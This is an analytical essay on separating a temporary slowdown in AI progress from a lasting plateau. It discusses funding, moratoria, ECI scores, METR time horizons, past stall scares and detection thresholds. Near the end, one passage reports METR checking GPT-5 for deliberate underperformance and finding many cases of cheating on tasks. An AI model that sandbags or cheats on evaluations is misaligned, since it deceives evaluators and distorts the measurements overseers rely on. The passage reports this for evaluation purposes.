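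A moratorium could cause a funding contraction before it became law. Lenders won't make a ten-year loan for a data center if they think Congress will soon forbid the training it was meant for. The loss of funding would make the ban's effects harder to reverse, because companies would need to find investors again before they could catch up.

Some causes of a halt would partly offset each other. A funding bust would relieve the shortages of memory, turbines and electricians, so any company that still had money could build faster and more cheaply. It might also make a ban seem less urgent, since legislators are unlikely to put much effort into stopping an industry that appears to be stopping on its own. Supply limits can also soften a bust, because companies that had to wait for electricity will have built less excess capacity before the bust starts.

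Rapid progress makes a funding contraction less likely and a moratorium more likely. It brings in revenue and keeps investors interested, but it also alarms voters, legislators and the companies' own staff. Slow progress has the opposite effects. The two events are therefore less likely to happen together than if they were independent, and the chance that at least one happens is a little higher.

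A serious accident would be the exception. If AI agents took down a large part of the internet, as Amodei fears, customers might stop using them in the same week that Congress began drafting a ban. The hyperscalers would then have to decide whether to keep building while both their revenue and their legal right to train were in doubt.

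## Progress measurements: telling a temporary slowdown from a lasting plateau

If the hyperscalers stopped building data centers, new models would eventually improve less than they used to. The same would happen if extra compute stopped producing better models. A slowdown caused by a shortage of money or chips would end once they were available again. But if extra compute had stopped helping, researchers would need a new method, and nobody can say how long it would take to find one.

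### Inputs and returns

Telling a temporary slowdown from a lasting plateau requires measuring whether inputs (money, chips and research) are still growing and whether each added unit of effective compute still improves models.

| | Added compute still improves models | Added compute hardly improves models |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs growing | Continued scaling | Technical plateau, until someone finds a better method |
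| Inputs flat or falling | Slowdown or halt, which ends when inputs recover. If a law or a physical shortage prevents recovery, it lasts | Plateau followed by a bust. New money alone would not restart progress |

The bottom-left cell covers both a credit crunch and a lasting block, such as a well-enforced international ban or the loss of Taiwan's chip factories. Benchmarks can't distinguish them, because more compute would still improve models in either case. Telling them apart requires looking at the law, or at how soon anyone could build new factories.

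A plateau in progress could easily lead to a funding bust. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study METR's time-horizon chart for signs that the boom is tapering off. Even a mistaken report of a stall could therefore reduce funding. Anyone who looked only after the bust would find both inputs and progress falling, and would have to work out which fell first.

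The top ECI score rises 14 points a year while training compute grows fivefold, which gives a rough baseline of 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the score's growth then fell to 6 points a year. If compute were still growing fivefold a year, the return would have dropped to about 9 points per tenfold increase, a bad sign for scaling. But if compute growth had slowed to twofold a year, the return would still be about 20 points, and the slowdown would be due to a shortage of chips. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how fast training compute is growing, and companies rarely publish that figure.

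The 20 points include gains from better methods. Dividing by effective compute, which grows perhaps 15-fold a year, gives about 12 points per tenfold increase. This is closer to what the test is meant to measure, but training compute is the safer denominator because the effective-compute figure is partly circular. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from how little compute a model needs to reach a given score, so if scores stalled, their estimate of effective compute would fall too, and dividing by it would overstate the return.

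### Which signals move first

A funding contraction would reach the measurements in a fairly predictable order. The delays below are rough and depend mostly on construction times.

| Signal | Where it appears | Delay after lenders pull back |
|---|---|---|
| Credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) | Bond markets | Days |
| Capex guidance | Quarterly results | Up to 3 months |
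| Chip orders | Suppliers' forecasts and backlogs | 3–6 months |
| Construction starts | Permits and satellite images | 3–12 months |
| Training compute | Estimates for newly released models | 12–24 months |
| ECI and time horizon | Tests of those models | 15–30 months |

The early signals give the most false alarms. For example, credit spreads widened in the autumn of 2026 while the hyperscalers were still raising their spending. Chip sales are a good compromise between timeliness and reliability, and Epoch AI keeps open databases of chip sales and imports, with the import data drawn partly from customs records. But sales follow orders by months, so they can stay high after new orders fall, while suppliers work through a backlog.

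Benchmark scores would be the last measurement to show a slowdown, because companies would finish most of the data centers they had paid for. Labs would train larger models there and release them some months later. They could also hide a chip shortage for another year or so by moving chips from experiments to training.

Methods would also keep improving. The index rises 12 points per tenfold gain in effective compute, so the 3.2-fold improvement calculated earlier for a two-year freeze would add about 6 points. That is less than half a year's growth at the current rate, but enough to produce new records.

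If lenders had withdrawn in December 2026, scores might have departed from their trend between early 2028 and mid-2029. Confirming the change would take about another year, so anyone who needs to detect a funding contraction early has to watch spending and chips.

In a technical plateau, scores would weaken first, while companies were still ordering chips, and credit trouble would follow once investors noticed. A moratorium on training would stop the growth of training compute on its first day, perhaps with no earlier warning from credit markets. The order of these events is therefore evidence about the cause, though investors could change the order if they suspected a plateau before the benchmarks showed it.

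### The pretraining wall of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. They reported similar disappointments at other labs. Around the same time, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, said that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. Many people concluded that AI progress as a whole was about to stall.

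Some evidence did point to a slowdown. Epoch AI has since calculated scores of 126.2 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 129.4 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI's main chat model had gained about three points in 20 months. OpenAI's later perplexity figures also suggest that pretraining was improving slowly.

The mistake was to treat pretraining as the only way to scale. OpenAI had already released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September, and the full version scored 142.7 in December, 13 points above GPT-4o. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6, well above GPT-4o but below o1, which was ten weeks older.

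Measured progress had sped up before the reports appeared, an irony Todd also notes. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the growth of the top ECI score to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024. Observers could not have checked this in November 2024, because Epoch AI had not yet created the index, but they could have noticed that a different kind of model was already outperforming the ones in the reports.

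### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between faster and slower versions made the model seem worse than it was. Many users asked for GPT-4o back. Commentators who had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 inferred that scaling had stopped producing large improvements.

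GPT-5 scores 150.0, 24 points above the original GPT-4 but only 3 above o3, which OpenAI had released in April. People were comparing GPT-5 with the models they already used. When a company releases a better model every few months, each release looks minor, even if the gains add up quickly.

A straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 rises about 14 points a year, and GPT-5 is almost exactly on it. The largest shortfall in the series came two months after GPT-5, when GPT-5 Pro set a record by just 0.3 points and fell 2.2 points below the line, but it caused much less alarm than GPT-5 had. GPT-5.2 Pro was back on the line by December, and GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7 by April 2026.

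The 2024 reports were based on a real slowdown in one method, but the index shows almost no slowdown to support the reaction to GPT-5. Both times, people drew their conclusion within weeks and from very few models. Neither money nor chips had run short in either case, so a true stall would have meant a technical plateau, which is the hardest of these outcomes to establish quickly.

### How long it takes to detect a real slowdown

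If ECI growth suddenly dropped from 14 points a year to 6, scores would fall behind the old trend by 8 points a year, or 4 points after six months.

A 4-point shortfall is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in a new model's score. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points either way. The scores of the models that define the trend are uncertain too. If two models' errors were independent, the margin on the difference between their scores would be about 4.5 points, which is more than the shortfall.

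Errors in the models' scores are probably not independent, because the models take many of the same tests. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version of the index that allows direct comparisons between models and improves its uncertainty estimates. The record-setting models have also stayed closer to the trend line than their uncertainty intervals would suggest, typically deviating by 1.2 points. Six months of results would therefore give good reason to suspect a slowdown, at least if several new models all fell below the line.

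Measuring the new growth rate takes longer. The table assumes that new models set records about seven times a year, as they have since late 2024. It gives each 90% margin as a range, with the low end based on a scatter of 1.2 points around the line and the high end on a scatter of 2 points.

| Months after the change | Points below old trend | New records | Margin on the new growth rate, points a year |
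|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | ±5 to ±9 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | ±3 to ±6 |
| 12 | 8 | 7 | ±2 to ±4 |
| 18 | 12 | 10 | ±1 to ±2 |

Since the two growth rates differ by 8 points a year, the evidence is inconclusive after six months, fairly good after nine and strong after twelve. Slower progress would also mean fewer records, which would delay a conclusion somewhat.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration using a stricter procedure that would work just as well for a slowdown. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the following months, and repeated the process as they added more models. Their main measure was the prediction error over the next six months. They also dropped models one at a time to see whether the best-predicting curve changed. For one of their four metrics, based on a set of unusual programming problems, they had only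 about a year of data from before reasoning models, and they warned that this limited their power to detect a break.

A year of data can show that progress has slowed, but not that the slowdown will last. The top ECI score rose only 2.6 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, which would have looked like near-stagnation to an observer at the time who had today's index. OpenAI's o1-mini then scored 136.6 in September 2024, more than 10 points above GPT-4 and almost exactly 18 months after its release. Eighteen months therefore looks like the shortest sensible wait before calling a stall a plateau, though that estimate comes from a single episode and could still be too short.

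### Benchmarks that run out of room

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. After that, further progress hardly shows. Epoch AI describes the expected score with this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model's ability is its ECI score, and a benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the ARC-AGI puzzles a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on them, while an equal improvement from 162 to 172 would raise the score only from 97% to 99.6%. On a chart of that benchmark alone, the second improvement would look like a plateau.

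The index avoids much of this by combining many tests (59, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*). It still needs hard tests, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. If new benchmarks arrived too slowly, the best models might get no rating. The formula also never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that this choice affects the results.

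Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that each update refits all the models together, so a model's score can also change when nobody has retested it. In data from around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in a later version GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Shifts of that size don't matter over several years, but they could create or remove half of the 4-point gap in the example.

### Too few long tasks

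Time horizons have a similar problem at the top of the scale. Most of the tasks METR originally used to estimate horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted when it added longer ones. Once a model can do nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a few tasks.

The result is a very wide range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours. That covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. The slowdown in the ECI example would leave time horizons only about 40% below trend after six months, if 5 ECI points still correspond to one doubling, as they roughly did when Epoch AI launched the index. A single model's time horizon could not reveal a slowdown of that size, and an apparent acceleration could equally result from a model happening to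 solve a few long tasks.

Gary Marcus suggests a partial way around this in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He points out that even a model that can solve nearly all of METR's tasks half the time has plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95% reliability. He uses this to argue that people overrate the chart, but it also means researchers could keep tracking progress at a stricter standard while they prepare longer tasks.

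Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Errors in the human times hardly change the growth rate, but unrealistic tasks could hide a plateau. In METR's tasks, software can mostly check the answers, no other agents are involved and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Models could keep improving at such work while improving little on messier projects. Naam believes the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work is already widening, so a good test for a plateau needs some measure of the work people actually delegate.

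### Models the public never sees

Anthropic had three internal models better than any public one when METR investigated the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement). Including those models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. It also made it much harder to argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, which Zvi Mowshowitz points out one could argue from the public models alone.

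Withholding models can also look like a slowdown. If every company began holding its models back about three and a half months longer than before, the best public score would fall 4 points below trend, as in the ECI example. The gap would then stop growing, because the delayed models would still be improving at 14 points a year. In a real slowdown, the gap would reach 8 points after a year. Outsiders can therefore tell a fixed delay from slower progress if they wait. If companies kept lengthening the delay, or stopped releasing their best models, only people with access to the labs could tell the difference.

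### More compute at the time of use

A company can raise a model's score by letting it work longer on each answer, as OpenAI does with the Pro versions of its models. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5, but the advantage grew to 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5.

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's best score rose by 11.7 points. About a quarter of that, or 3 points, is the Pro version's advantage over the ordinary one, though the individual scores are too uncertain for an exact figure. If the underlying models had slowed to 6 points a year, that advantage could have hidden the slowdown for four or five months.

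Companies could do more of this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Scores could therefore keep rising for a while after larger training runs had stopped helping, but each task would cost more. Comparing models at the same cost per task would reveal this, as long as the comparison adjusts for falling chip prices.

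Models can also distort the results. Before GPT-5's release, METR looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, which could make progress look slower than it was. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged this unlikely but reported many cases of cheating, which makes progress look faster than it was if evaluators miss it.

### Observations that would settle the question

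The thresholds below come from the calculations above where possible and are otherwise judgments. When compute grows slowly, the expected gains are smaller relative to measurement error, so returns take longer to measure. Some of the waiting periods are therefore 18 months.

| Observation | Threshold | Waiting period | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four hyperscalers | A third below the year before | Two quarters | Slowdown from lack of funding |
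| Computing power of chips sold | Below the year before, while rental prices fall | Two quarters | Slowdown from lack of funding or demand |
| Computing power of chips sold | Below the year before, while rental prices rise | Two quarters | Slowdown from lack of supply |
| Growth in training compute | Below 2.5× a year, while ECI still gains at least 15 points per tenfold increase | 18 months | Slowdown that should reverse |
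| ECI growth after funding or permission returns | Above 12 points a year | 12–18 months after new chips start running | Slowdown, now over |
| ECI gain after a tenfold increase in training compute | Under 5 points at two or more companies, counting internal models | 18 months | Technical plateau |
| Time horizons at 50% and 80% success | Both double less than once a year despite fivefold growth in compute, with at least 20 tasks longer than the best model's horizon | 12 months, then 6 more to confirm | Technical plateau |
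| Agents' success on delegated work of fixed length and difficulty | Up less than 5 percentage points, from a starting level below 80%, while compute keeps growing | 18 months | Technical plateau |
| A training ban, or the loss of leading chip factories | No end date or replacement capacity in sight, while experiments on existing chips still improve models | 24 months | Durable block |
| Gap between the best public ECI score and its old trend | Changes by less than 2 points | 12 months | Later releases, with no slowdown in the labs |
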